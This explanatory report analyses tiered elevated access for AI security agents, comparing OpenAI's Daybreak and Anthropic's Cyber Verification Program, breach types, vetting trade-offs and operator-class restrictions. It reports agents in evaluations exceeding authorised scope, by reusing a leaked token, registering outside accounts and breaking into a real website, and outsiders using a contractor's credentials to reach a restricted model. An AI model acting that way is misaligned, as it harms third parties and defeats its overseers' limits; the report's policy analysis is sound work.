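# Tiered Permissions for AI Agents After Misuse: Designing the Tiers and Detecting Breaches

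## What graded access for AI agents is, and who can break its rules

Graded access means giving some users of an AI system wider permissions than others, usually on stricter conditions. It matters most for agents, which are AI models that pursue goals by taking actions through tools, credentials and networks, such as running a program, logging in to a server or sending requests across the internet. The provider is the company that runs the model and sets the terms of access. The operator is the person or organisation that holds the account, deploys the agent and answers for its use. Elevated access is any permission beyond what an ordinary account or agent receives by default, such as use of a model that refuses fewer security requests, working passwords or an open internet connection. Providers divide elevated access into named tiers, each with its own permissions, entry requirements and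 monitoring. A breach is any act outside a tier's permissions or conditions, whether by the operator or the agent.

In an invented example, a hospital group hires a thirty-person firm to do penetration testing, which means attacking a client's computer systems, with the client's consent, to find the weak points before a criminal does. The contract lists two of the hospital's networks and a copy of its patient portal, but not the outside company that runs the hospital's payroll. The firm hands much of the job to an agent, which scans the listed systems, looks for flaws, tries to exploit them and drafts a report. Default models refuse much of this work, so the firm applies for elevated access. The AI company is the provider, the firm is the operator, and the hospital group owns the resources that the agent may touch.

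### Who sets the permissions

Each of the three parties controls something the other two do not. The provider decides which model the firm may use and which requests that model refuses. The firm decides which of its staff may use the agent and which tools the agent gets. The hospital decides which systems are open to testing and which credentials work on them.

Existing schemes separate the first two decisions. OpenAI explains in its help page for Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, that even after approval, reduced refusals stay off by default until the customer's administrator enables them for particular users or projects. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, administrators of large accounts likewise assign access by role or workspace. Administrators on Anthropic's smaller Team plan cannot do this, so everyone in the organisation gets access.

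Neither company can consent to a test on the hospital's behalf. According to OpenAI's help page, Daybreak approval does not authorise activity on systems that the customer neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams (staff who attack their own employer's systems) to confirm that someone with authority over those systems authorises each test in advance. Anthropic's tiers cover only a customer's internal work, so the penetration testers, who work for clients, would need a second approval. This is usually for a managed service in which their own staff run the model and the hospital receives only finished, reviewed results.

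*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, defines the relevant terms more precisely. Authority is the range of resources a party may reach and effects it may produce. A permission is a rule that allows one specific operation. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions, and an approval is an explicit confirmation that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens the grant. The survey also distinguishes what an agent can invoke from what it may do. The firm's scanning tool can probably reach the payroll company's servers, but that doesn't give the agent permission to scan them. Permission at one boundary also doesn't carry over to the next. For example, a password that lets the agent open the patient portal gives it no right to send what it finds there to an outside service for analysis.

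This arrangement has a weakness because the provider usually cannot see the contract. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked for a test of a known exploit against a live target at a named web address. The model for ordinary verified defenders declined and offered a check that involved no attack. The more permissive model built the attack workflow and tried it on a local test service. The request, as printed, contained no evidence of who owned the target. The request was treated differently because of the account's tier, and the provider was relying on the operator to have the owner's consent.

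### Three kinds of breach

Misuse is a breach in which the operator uses the agent for a prohibited purpose. A manager at the firm might have the agent target a rival's network, or target the payroll company to impress the hospital with an extra finding. OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse covers both cases because it prohibits dual-use activity (work that can serve legitimate or harmful ends) carried out with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. The response to misuse has to change the operator's permissions, since any new passwords would go to the person who gave the order.

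In the second kind of breach, an outsider uses the operator's access. The best-known case involves Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 to only a small group of organisations because of its hacking ability. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, reportedly with the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. According to Fortune (2026), they also guessed the model's location with the help of leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity extended beyond the contractor's environment.

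"Theft" is a slightly loose word for this, since the contractor's employee seems to have been a member of the group and not its victim. Still, the case shows a limit of identity checks, which establish who opened an account but not who is using it. If a criminal stole the penetration testers' login, the provider would first need to cancel the credentials, end every open session and work out what the intruder had done. Demoting the firm (moving it to a tier with fewer permissions or closer monitoring) would penalise the victim and leave the thief with whatever the lower tier allows. If the firm was careless with its passwords, it may deserve a separate penalty, but that can wait until the intruder is out.

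The third kind is an unauthorised action that the agent takes without anyone ordering it. Two incidents that OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August closely resemble the hospital example. In the first, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had told agents to break into a simulated network. It had specified which systems were in and out of scope, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The setup did not work. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. It counted 19 such events, two of them by the OpenAI model.

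The second incident was at Irregular, a security-testing company. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and one fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. A model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and used credentials it found to operate the site.

OpenAI points out that both tests ran with reduced safeguards that do not reflect ordinary deployment. That caveat is fair for ordinary accounts but less reassuring for elevated tiers, whose customers apply for reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that models running with reduced safeguards carry added risk from misalignment as well as from misuse.

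Both incidents could have happened without the model having a hostile motive. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) compares delegating tasks to AI with the principal-agent problem in economics, where someone delegates work to a party whose motives differ from their own. It says most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but cites controlled experiments in which models did conceal aims. An agent with no hidden agenda can still cause harm if its objective is incomplete. The institute said its incident may have happened partly because it had not told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet.

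Suppose the firm's agent finds a payroll password on a hospital server and logs in with it. Somebody must stop the run, cancel the password and tell the payroll company. Somebody must then fix whatever made the login possible, which might be a vague instruction, an open network route or a tendency of the model. The firm can fix the first two, but only the provider can retrain the model. Other operators use the same model, so penalizing one firm would leave them all exposed. The firm is still partly responsible if it had switched off a check that would have caught the login.

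All three breaches may begin with the same entry in the provider's records, a login to the payroll company from the firm's account. Telling them apart requires the instructions the agent received, the history of who signed in, and the steps the agent took on its own.

### Status, conduct and the trouble with all or nothing

Providers restrict operators on two grounds. A status-based restriction depends on an operator's characteristics, such as its ownership or location. Mild examples are Anthropic's rule that only organisations can enter its two upper tiers and OpenAI's minimum age of 18 for individual applicants. A conduct-based restriction depends on what an operator or agent has done. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists severity and repeat behaviour among the factors that inform enforcement, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw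 access when it sees activity that violates its policies.

Some restrictions respond to what a user appears to have done, before anyone has established what happened. For example, OpenAI has trained GPT‑6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A flag is a monitor's signal that an act or account may be in breach of the rules, and it can be wrong.

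Providers grade access because some work is dual-use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from someone planning to repair the software or to break into a system that runs it. Anthropic, in a note on widening access to its Mythos models, called it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise enough for such work. A provider that refuses every doubtful request turns away a hospital's security testers as well as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

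In August 2026 OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT‑5.6 Sol with standard safeguards completed 1.5% of them, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a version for approved customers in the upper tier, completed 95.0%. A provider with only those two settings and no vetting would have to give the hospital's testers the same one as any stranger who could pay. The tier in between is meant for everyday defence, such as analysing malware or checking that a repair works. It scored 2.0% because the test covered advanced requests that its model still refuses. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and a completion rate doesn't measure how much honest work the refusals block in practice.

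Responding to a breach is just as crude if a provider can only impose a ban. It must either end the hospital test halfway because of one mistyped address or take no action. With tiers, it can remove one permission or watch the account more closely while the rest of the work continues.

A provider can also grade access by what the customer receives from the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it. A customer who receives only a suggested repair or a security alert has far less opportunity to misuse the model. This would be a poor substitute for direct access for the penetration testers, since steering the agent is most of their job.

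In November 2026, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relayed a TechCrunch report that some researchers consider OpenAI's defender tier too limited. They say attackers can take an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and remove its guardrails. If they are right, a strict tier may hinder honest operators more than it hinders determined criminals.

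### From one pilot to several tiers

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would soon offer tiered access for cyberdefence, but said it had not yet decided which capabilities it needed to restrict. Its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% with GPT‑5 in August to 76% with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max in November.

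The Trusted Access for Cyber programme began as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT‑5.3‑Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to face fewer obstacles in security work, and a limited set of organisations could seek more permissive models by invitation. Members still had to follow the ordinary usage policies, with explicit bans on stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) later described the change as a move from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

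In April OpenAI added access tiers and a model trained to refuse less, and set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that risk depends on the user, the trust signals around that user and the level of access, as well as the model. According to TechInformed's summary, an accompanying policy plan rejected both unrestricted release and restricting frontier capabilities to a few selected organisations.

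Anthropic started with a much smaller group. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, gave Mythos Preview to organisations that secure critical software. ITPro reported that the company invited security professionals to a separate Cyber Verification Program when it released Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model. That programme had a single level of access. By autumn the two companies had similar schemes. OpenAI split its scheme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August, and Anthropic moved to three tiers on 6 October, with the Glasswing members in the highest. Neither has kept one arrangement for much longer than six months, so there is little long-term evidence about how any of them works.

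### The order of the work

A provider that runs such a scheme has six tasks, each of which depends on the ones before it. It first sets the tiers, so that the penetration-testing firm knows what it may do and what it must prove to qualify. It then sets rules for classes of operators, which decide whether a firm with a certain owner or location may apply at all. While the agent runs, the provider, the firm and the hospital each enforce part of the limits, because leaving the payroll company out of the contract does not by itself block a connection to it. The provider's fourth task is to detect breaches that enforcement did not prevent. Its fifth is to respond, based on which of the three kinds of breach the evidence supports. The last is to decide on reinstatement, the return of permissions after a demotion or suspension, which requires knowing what went wrong and whether anyone has fixed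 it.

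## Setting the tiers: what each permits and demands

OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, both for security work, have the most detailed public rules of any graded-access schemes. Their tiers loosen the safeguards that stop ordinary customers. OpenAI divides these safeguards into system-level blocks and model-level refusals. A system-level block is a control outside the model that stops, slows or reroutes a request before the model completes it. In a model-level refusal, the model itself responds but declines to help. A provider can switch off an outside filter for one customer, but changing what a model refuses usually takes more training.

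### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak has two tiers above the ordinary service: Blue for everyday defence and Red for advanced testing and research. In November 2026 OpenAI added a further approval within Red for its newest security model, GPT‑6 Cyber. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), OpenAI rated that model "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, compared with "High" for its predecessor, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. The table gives OpenAI's rules as of the end of November.

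| | Standard | Blue | Red | Red with GPT‑6 Cyber approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Threat modelling, code review, patching, general defence | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response, patch checks | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Same as Red |
| Models that refuse less | None | GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Blue's models, plus GPT‑6 Astra, the GPT‑6.1 and 6.2 models and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | Red's models, plus GPT‑6 Cyber |
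| Eligible applicants | No application needed | Adults, organisations, governments | Businesses and enterprises; individuals only by exception | Red organisations that OpenAI approves for the model |
| Evidence | None | Individuals: identity check. Organisations: security capabilities, planned work, account details | Same kinds of information, separate approval | Separate approval and a check of the security set-up |
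| User limit | Not applicable | None published | None published | None published |
| Account security | Ordinary login | Individuals: hardware key. Organisations: separate onboarding | Organisational onboarding | Also a list of permitted internet addresses |
| Data retention | Existing settings | Existing settings | Existing settings | Zero-retention projects need extra safety processing |
| Review time | Not applicable | No published target | No published target | No published target |

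Blue keeps the standard safeguards on the flagship, GPT‑6 Astra, and on the GPT‑6.1 and GPT‑6.2 models. If an organisation also has Red approval, its Blue users get fewer refusals on Astra and the GPT‑6.1 models, but reduced refusals on the GPT‑6.2 models require Red itself. In mid-November OpenAI was working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Until it does, a defender with only Blue must choose between Astra with standard safeguards and another model that refuses less.

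Even on the models it covers, Blue removes only the outside filters and leaves the model's trained refusals in place. In August OpenAI published responses to a request for code that would bypass a Mac's password store and decrypt browser cookies. GPT‑5.6 Sol declined under both the standard service and Blue. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the earlier Red model, also declined, and only GPT‑5.6‑Cyber complied. The trained refusals also explain why Blue scored barely higher than the standard service in the August test of advanced requests. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber completed 57.3% of those requests, so it turned away more than two in five even for customers who had passed the stricter review.

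### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic gives all three of its tiers the same models, from its Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet families, and varies how much the safeguards block. Customers without approval can still use its general models to review code, patch known issues and triage alerts. These were the rules Anthropic published as of 2 December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
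|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, vulnerability triage and validation | Authorised penetration testing, imitation of real attackers, exploit and offensive tool development | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the highest-severity techniques |
| Eligible applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
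| Evidence | Identity or business verification, description of the work | Also proof of the team's standing and testing record | Also proof of authority over such tests and a list of work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit; individual approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Account security | Multi-factor login, new API keys every seven days; stricter from 15 December | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
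| Data retention | Required, with exemptions | Required, with exemptions | Required, with exemptions |
| Review target | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | No set target; review with the US government |

The proof required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs one item in its own name, such as accreditation from the security-testing body CREST, full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.

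In-house red teams must show that their employer runs a serious security programme, either with an independent audit certificate or with a bug bounty that has been paying outsiders for at least a year. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for the Specialized tier. Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure.

Defense Access is due to become stricter on 15 December 2026, a change Anthropic still listed as upcoming on 2 December. Until then, customers need some form of multi-factor login and must replace their API keys, the strings that programs use to identify themselves, at least every seven days. After that date, they need a phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey that will not work on a fake website, and can no longer use long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends replacing those keys with the system described in *Secure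 access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), which gives programs short-lived credentials of limited scope. A thief can currently use a stolen key for up to a week, but would have less time with one of these credentials. According to Anthropic's October guidance, members of the old programme keep their existing security terms for the models they already use.

Anthropic enforces some of its demands in software and takes others largely on trust. In its developer console, a workspace (a separate area of the account with its own users) stays inactive until its login settings meet the tier's rules. For background checks and company-controlled devices, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that they are in place, and a dishonest applicant could easily sign a false attestation.

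OpenAI's strictest published login rule applies to individuals on Blue. They need a physical security key, and a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. They must also turn on a setting that OpenAI describes in *Advanced Account Security*. It disables password login and account recovery by email or text message. This blocks two common ways to steal an account, but a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

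### Choices in the design

The number of tiers should depend on how many groups of customers differ in both need and risk. Anthropic tested its own tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model plans and carries out a multi-stage cyber operation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards. With no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

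The large gap between Defense and Red Team justifies keeping those tiers apart, although the four successes suggest that the lower tier allows some offensive work. The case for a third tier needs other evidence, because Red Team's 68% matches the 67.6% that the model achieved with no safeguards, a baseline given in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The benchmark apparently did not test the actions that Anthropic still blocks for Red Team customers, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. The test was also small, and Anthropic ran it on its own product.

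Extra tiers make a scheme harder to use. On Daybreak, a request gets looser treatment only if the organisation has the right approval, an administrator has enabled that treatment for the project or user, the model supports it at that tier and, in many cases, the user has switched it on. If any of these conditions is not met, an approved tester will see ordinary refusals and may not know why. Anthropic's scheme is simpler here because its tiers do not change from model to model.

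Both companies prohibit some uses at every tier. Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. These bans apply even if the owner consents, so a client that wants to test whether its website can withstand a flood of traffic needs a tester with other tools. The ban on stated malicious intent probably catches few careful attackers, because they would leave out their motive. OpenAI's abuse policy depends more on intent and authorisation, so consent matters more.

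The schemes also differ in what an approval applies to. OpenAI can decide separately for each request whether to reduce refusals. In Codex, its coding agent, reduced refusals are off by default. This is a fine-grained form of least privilege, the principle that an agent holds only the permissions its current task needs. For example, an agent that repairs code and then tests exploits needs looser safeguards only while testing exploits. The setting protects better against accidents than against stolen credentials, because an intruder with the right login can also turn it on.

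Anthropic grants access at the coarser level of the role, workspace or account, and on its smaller plans access turns on automatically after approval. It advises customers to keep each tier in its own workspace and to give most staff no special access. In the developer console, every administrator counts toward the user limit, and if a Red Team customer exceeds 75 users, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

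Anthropic grants an applicant any lower tier it qualifies for while reviewing its request for a higher one, and also if it rejects that request. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days. OpenAI treats Blue and Red as separate approvals and does not promise Blue to a firm that fails to get Red. Anthropic's approach reduces the harm of a wrong rejection. It makes sense when the missing evidence concerns skill or experience, since a firm without certified testers may still be a safe defender, but a firm that submitted a forged certificate should get neither tier.

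Data retention is the clearest difference in principle. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep records so that it can monitor for misuse. It exempts organisations that already have an exemption for its Claude Fable or Mythos models, and plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud systems they control. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes an earlier version of the programme, in which a customer that normally kept no data could set up a separate workspace with retention on. OpenAI treats retention separately from Daybreak approval, although a GPT‑6 Cyber customer with zero retention must set up Private Safety Processing. Retention matters to security customers because the records of a test could reveal the client's weak points. But a provider without records has much less evidence to use when it investigates a breach.

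### Should demands rise with possible harm?

Both companies ask for more as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. The usual justification is expected harm, the chance that a tier admits an attacker multiplied by the damage the attacker could then do. If the possible damage rises tenfold, the provider must cut the chance of admitting an attacker to a tenth to keep expected harm the same.

This calculation leaves out the honest applicants that each demand turns away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 honest firms and 10 attackers apply for a tier. An identity check stops nine of the attackers and wrongly rejects 50 honest firms. Also requiring an accreditation would have a 50% chance of stopping the last attacker and would exclude another 95 honest firms. That is an average of 190 firms excluded for each attacker stopped, so the extra demand is worthwhile only if one attacker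 would do more harm with the tier than 190 honest firms would do good.

A more dangerous tier is more likely to justify stricter demands, but it doesn't always, because stronger models also help defenders more. OpenAI reported that GPT‑6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, compared with 166 for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Those exploits show Linux's maintainers which flaws are real and urgent, but criminals could use them to break into systems. Demands should therefore rise with harm where the harm from one wrongly admitted attacker grows faster than the benefit lost by excluding defenders. Critical infrastructure is a plausible case, since one successful attack on a power grid could affect millions of people and few firms have any reason to test a grid's security.

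Light entry requirements are reasonable even for a powerful model if the customer never controls it directly. For example, Anthropic lets enterprise customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5 through a product that returns findings and suggested patches.

Demands also need to match the type of breach they are meant to prevent. Identity evidence helps against an operator who intends misuse, hardware keys against a thief, and limits on outbound connections against an agent that strays from its task. A provider that responds to a more dangerous model by asking only for more identity evidence does nothing more to stop thieves or straying agents. Anthropic's Red Team requirements address all three problems. OpenAI's hardware-key rule for individuals on Blue, its lowest vetted tier, also makes sense because a lone researcher has no security department to notice a stolen login.

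Finally, a low-risk tier can still produce a lot of harm if it has many users. Defense Access has no default limit on users, and a small chance of misuse by each of many thousands of people could add up to more misuse than a larger chance among a few dozen. That is a reason to tighten logins in the lowest tier, as Anthropic plans to do in December, even if that tier still requires little evidence.

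### What strict and lax demands cost

Excessive demands block or delay honest defenders. The companies' tests of each tier measure this poorly because they use advanced or offensive tasks, many of which the lower tiers are supposed to refuse. A direct measure would count how often each tier blocks work it permits. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still be blocked from such work but doesn't say how often. Individual complaints show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. For example, Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, described being blocked in April when he asked Anthropic's coding agent to find interesting patterns in git hook options, settings for scripts that run automatically when a programmer changes code.

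Delay is a little easier to see. Anthropic says high demand is pushing its Red Team reviews past the two-week target, but doesn't say by how much. For a small firm, a few weeks could mean losing a contract to a rival that already has access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued more broadly that access to models is now a source of competitive advantage in the industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Anthropic's published route for small firms helps with this. OpenAI's criteria, which include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, could favour already prominent companies.

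The best available figures on the value of access come from Project Glasswing, whose members used Claude Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The count comes from 33 reports by some of the partners, which sorted their findings differently. It is decent evidence that access was useful to the organisations Anthropic selected, but it can't show how many flaws went unfound at those left waiting, since some of them would have used other tools.

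A tier that demands too little of applicants lets attackers in. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and presents them as one layer alongside its other safeguards. Outsiders can also get in through a contractor, as in the Mythos Preview intrusion. OpenAI had to remove some individual accounts from Blue after correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It asked the affected users to reapply, but did not say how many there were or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have failed.

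The published measurements therefore cover what each tier unlocks and, roughly, what some admitted defenders achieved with it. Deciding how strict vetting should be also requires knowing the share of honest applicants it rejects and the share of attackers it admits. Neither company's programme rules include these figures. Even periodic counts of applications, rejections and later removals would help outsiders judge whether the demands are too high or too low.

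### Where the penetration testers would fit

The thirty-person firm hired by the hospital group would need Red under OpenAI's scheme and Red Team Access under Anthropic's. Blue and Defense Access would help the firm analyse a flaw but would probably stop the agent during the attack. In a test OpenAI published in November, GPT‑6 Astra under Blue refused every task that involved remotely exploiting a system, while GPT‑6 Cyber completed 95% of them.

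The firm can check in advance whether it meets most of Anthropic's criteria. Anthropic wants outside testers like this firm to apply themselves instead of relying on their client. The firm needs an Enterprise or API account, since the cheaper Team plan only allows access up to Defense Access. If it has no accreditation or CVE credit, two certified testers and a redacted report from an earlier job would meet much of what the small-firm route requires. Thirty people fit within the limit of 75, but only members of the testing team named in the application can join. The firm could use Defense Access while it waits, and would then need the separate approval for client work. It would also have to tell the hospital that Anthropic will retain data from the test, unless an exemption applies.

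OpenAI tells the firm less about what evidence is sufficient or how long the review will take. If the firm is approved, it can use GPT‑5.6‑Cyber straight away, but GPT‑6 Cyber would require another approval and a fixed list of internet addresses from which to connect. Daybreak's rules forbid the firm from sharing its access with the hospital. Data retention would depend on the firm's existing arrangement with OpenAI, which may suit a client that wants no record of its security weaknesses kept elsewhere.

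If one of the hospital's networks controlled ventilators or infusion pumps, Anthropic's safeguards might block parts of the test even under Red Team Access, because a mistake could injure a patient. Specialized Access is intended for systemically important infrastructure, and the firm might not qualify with a single hospital contract. If it didn't, its staff would have to test those devices by hand, preferably on spare equipment with no patient attached.

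## Stricter rules for restricted classes of operators

Some rules apply to every member of a class of operators before any of them has done anything wrong. The main classes are operators in unsupported regions, companies whose owners are in those regions, individuals, minors, and firms that pass access on to their customers. For example, a provider may turn away a penetration-testing firm because of who owns it, even if the firm has certified staff, good references and a signed contract.

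### Location and ownership

The simplest class rule depends on location. Anthropic does not sell its services in certain countries, including China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, but a company there can set up a subsidiary elsewhere and apply from that address. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) tries to prevent this by barring any organisation, wherever it operates, whose ownership structure subjects it to control from an unsupported region. That includes any entity in which companies headquartered in those regions own more than 50%, directly or indirectly.

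Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai buys 60% of the thirty-person firm that tests the hospital group. The firm's staff, offices and clients stay the same, but it loses Claude entirely, including the ordinary service. The result is the same if the buyer takes 60% of a holding company that owns the whole firm. The case is less clear if the holding company owns only 60% of the firm, because the buyer then has a majority at each step but an economic share of only 36%. The announcement doesn't explain how to count such stakes, although its broader wording about control would probably cover this one.

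Anthropic gives two main reasons. The first is that governments such as China's can legally require companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever the companies operate and whatever their employees would prefer. The second is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says subsidiaries could distil its models to compete with American and allied companies, or use them to build tools that end up serving foreign militaries.

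In TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*, lawyer Nicholas Cook called the ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. He thought its immediate commercial effect might be modest. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that it would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", which suggests that the banned firms were doing a fair amount of business with Anthropic.

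OpenAI and Google accept Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies as customers, which Anthropic would refuse to do. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that both companies had confirmed supplying Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies for alleged links to China's military. The sales were still legal because US export controls target particular entities and locations, and Singapore isn't restricted (The News International, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, 2026).

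### Individuals and minors

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains in its programme rules why it reserves its offensive security tiers for organisations. The likely reason is that an organisation has an administrator who can remove a user, colleagues who may notice odd behaviour, and a business to lose. A lone researcher has fewer of these checks, which justifies caution but isn't evidence of dishonesty.

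Anthropic's route for small testing firms makes it harder for individuals to qualify as organisations. The business must have been registered for at least a year, so an individual cannot register a company and immediately apply as an organisation. The route also requires two certified testers, which excludes a self-employed tester, however skilled, unless the business has one of the proofs that Anthropic asks of established firms.

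Age is an easier class to administer. Applicants can prove with an identity document that they meet OpenAI's minimum age of 18, and everyone leaves the restricted class on a known date. The rule delays some talented teenagers who find software flaws as a hobby, but the harm to them is fairly small because they can still use the standard models for code review and patching.

### Firms that pass access on

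When a firm resells access to a model or builds the model into a product, people the provider has never vetted can use it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let ordinary customers build products on Claude for their own users, but forbid them to resell the service without Anthropic's express approval. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, and its users must also comply with the regional policy.

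The terms for elevated access are much stricter. Anthropic treats independent bug bounty research as internal work, but each service or product for customers needs its own approval. Anthropic sorts these services and products into three types by how much control the customer gets.

| | What the customer can do | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, without prompting the model or seeing its raw output | Accepts applications |
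| Constrained product | Use a defensive security product, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Accepts applications for Defense Access only, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | Anything else, such as prompting the model | Not yet available |

The penetration testers' work for the hospital would be a managed service. A product that scanned the hospital's code every night and listed the flaws could count as constrained. A website where hospital staff could tell the agent which attack to try next would be unconstrained, and Anthropic would not approve it. A firm that serves customers without approval breaks the programme's terms, and Anthropic can remove it from the programme. Applicants must also name a company officer to sign off on the application, so that a particular person is accountable for it.

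Under Daybreak, OpenAI bans resale, proxying (relaying other people's requests), embedding and any other third-party access. It directs firms with customer-facing products to a separate partner programme. Because Daybreak permits authorised tests of other people's systems, OpenAI's rule seems to depend mostly on who uses the model, while Anthropic's also depends on whom the work is for. The testers could probably examine the hospital's network under ordinary Daybreak Red approval as long as nobody at the hospital used the model. But the service only loosely fits the term "internal use", so a careful firm would ask OpenAI first.

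These limits are also class rules, because they apply to honest resellers as well as careless ones. But a firm can move into a permitted category by changing its product, while the Shanghai-owned firm can do so only by changing its owner.

### The restricted-person rule for dangerous pathogens

Section 175b of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* combines status and conduct in one access rule. The section makes it a crime for a "restricted person" to ship, possess or receive certain dangerous biological agents and toxins. A knowing violation carries up to ten years in prison. Congress added the rule in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, according to a later U.S. Congress report. In the official copy of September 2025, the most recent amendment dates from July 2019.

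| Ground for restriction | Basis | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | Alleged conduct | When the indictment is no longer pending |
| Convicted of such a crime | Conduct | No end date in the section |
| Fugitive from justice | Conduct | When the person is no longer a fugitive |
| Unlawful user of a controlled substance | Conduct | When the use stops |
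| In the United States unlawfully | Immigration status | When that status changes |
| Adjudicated a "mental defective" (the statute's term) or committed to a mental institution | Status | No end date in the section |
| National of a country that the US designates as a sponsor of terrorism, without US permanent residence | Status | When the designation ends or the person's status changes |
| Acting for, or under the control of, such a country's government | Conduct or control | When the relationship ends |
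| Dishonourably discharged from the US armed forces | Past conduct | No end date in the section |
| Member of a terrorist organisation, or acting for one or under its control | Status and conduct | When the relationship ends |

The nationality rule has two limits that Anthropic's ownership rule lacks. It exempts permanent residents, whom the government has already examined individually, and it applies only while the Secretary of State's finding about the country remains in effect. The ground that covers acting for a foreign government is closer to Anthropic's worry about compulsion, but it requires an actual relationship, whereas Anthropic infers the risk from ownership.

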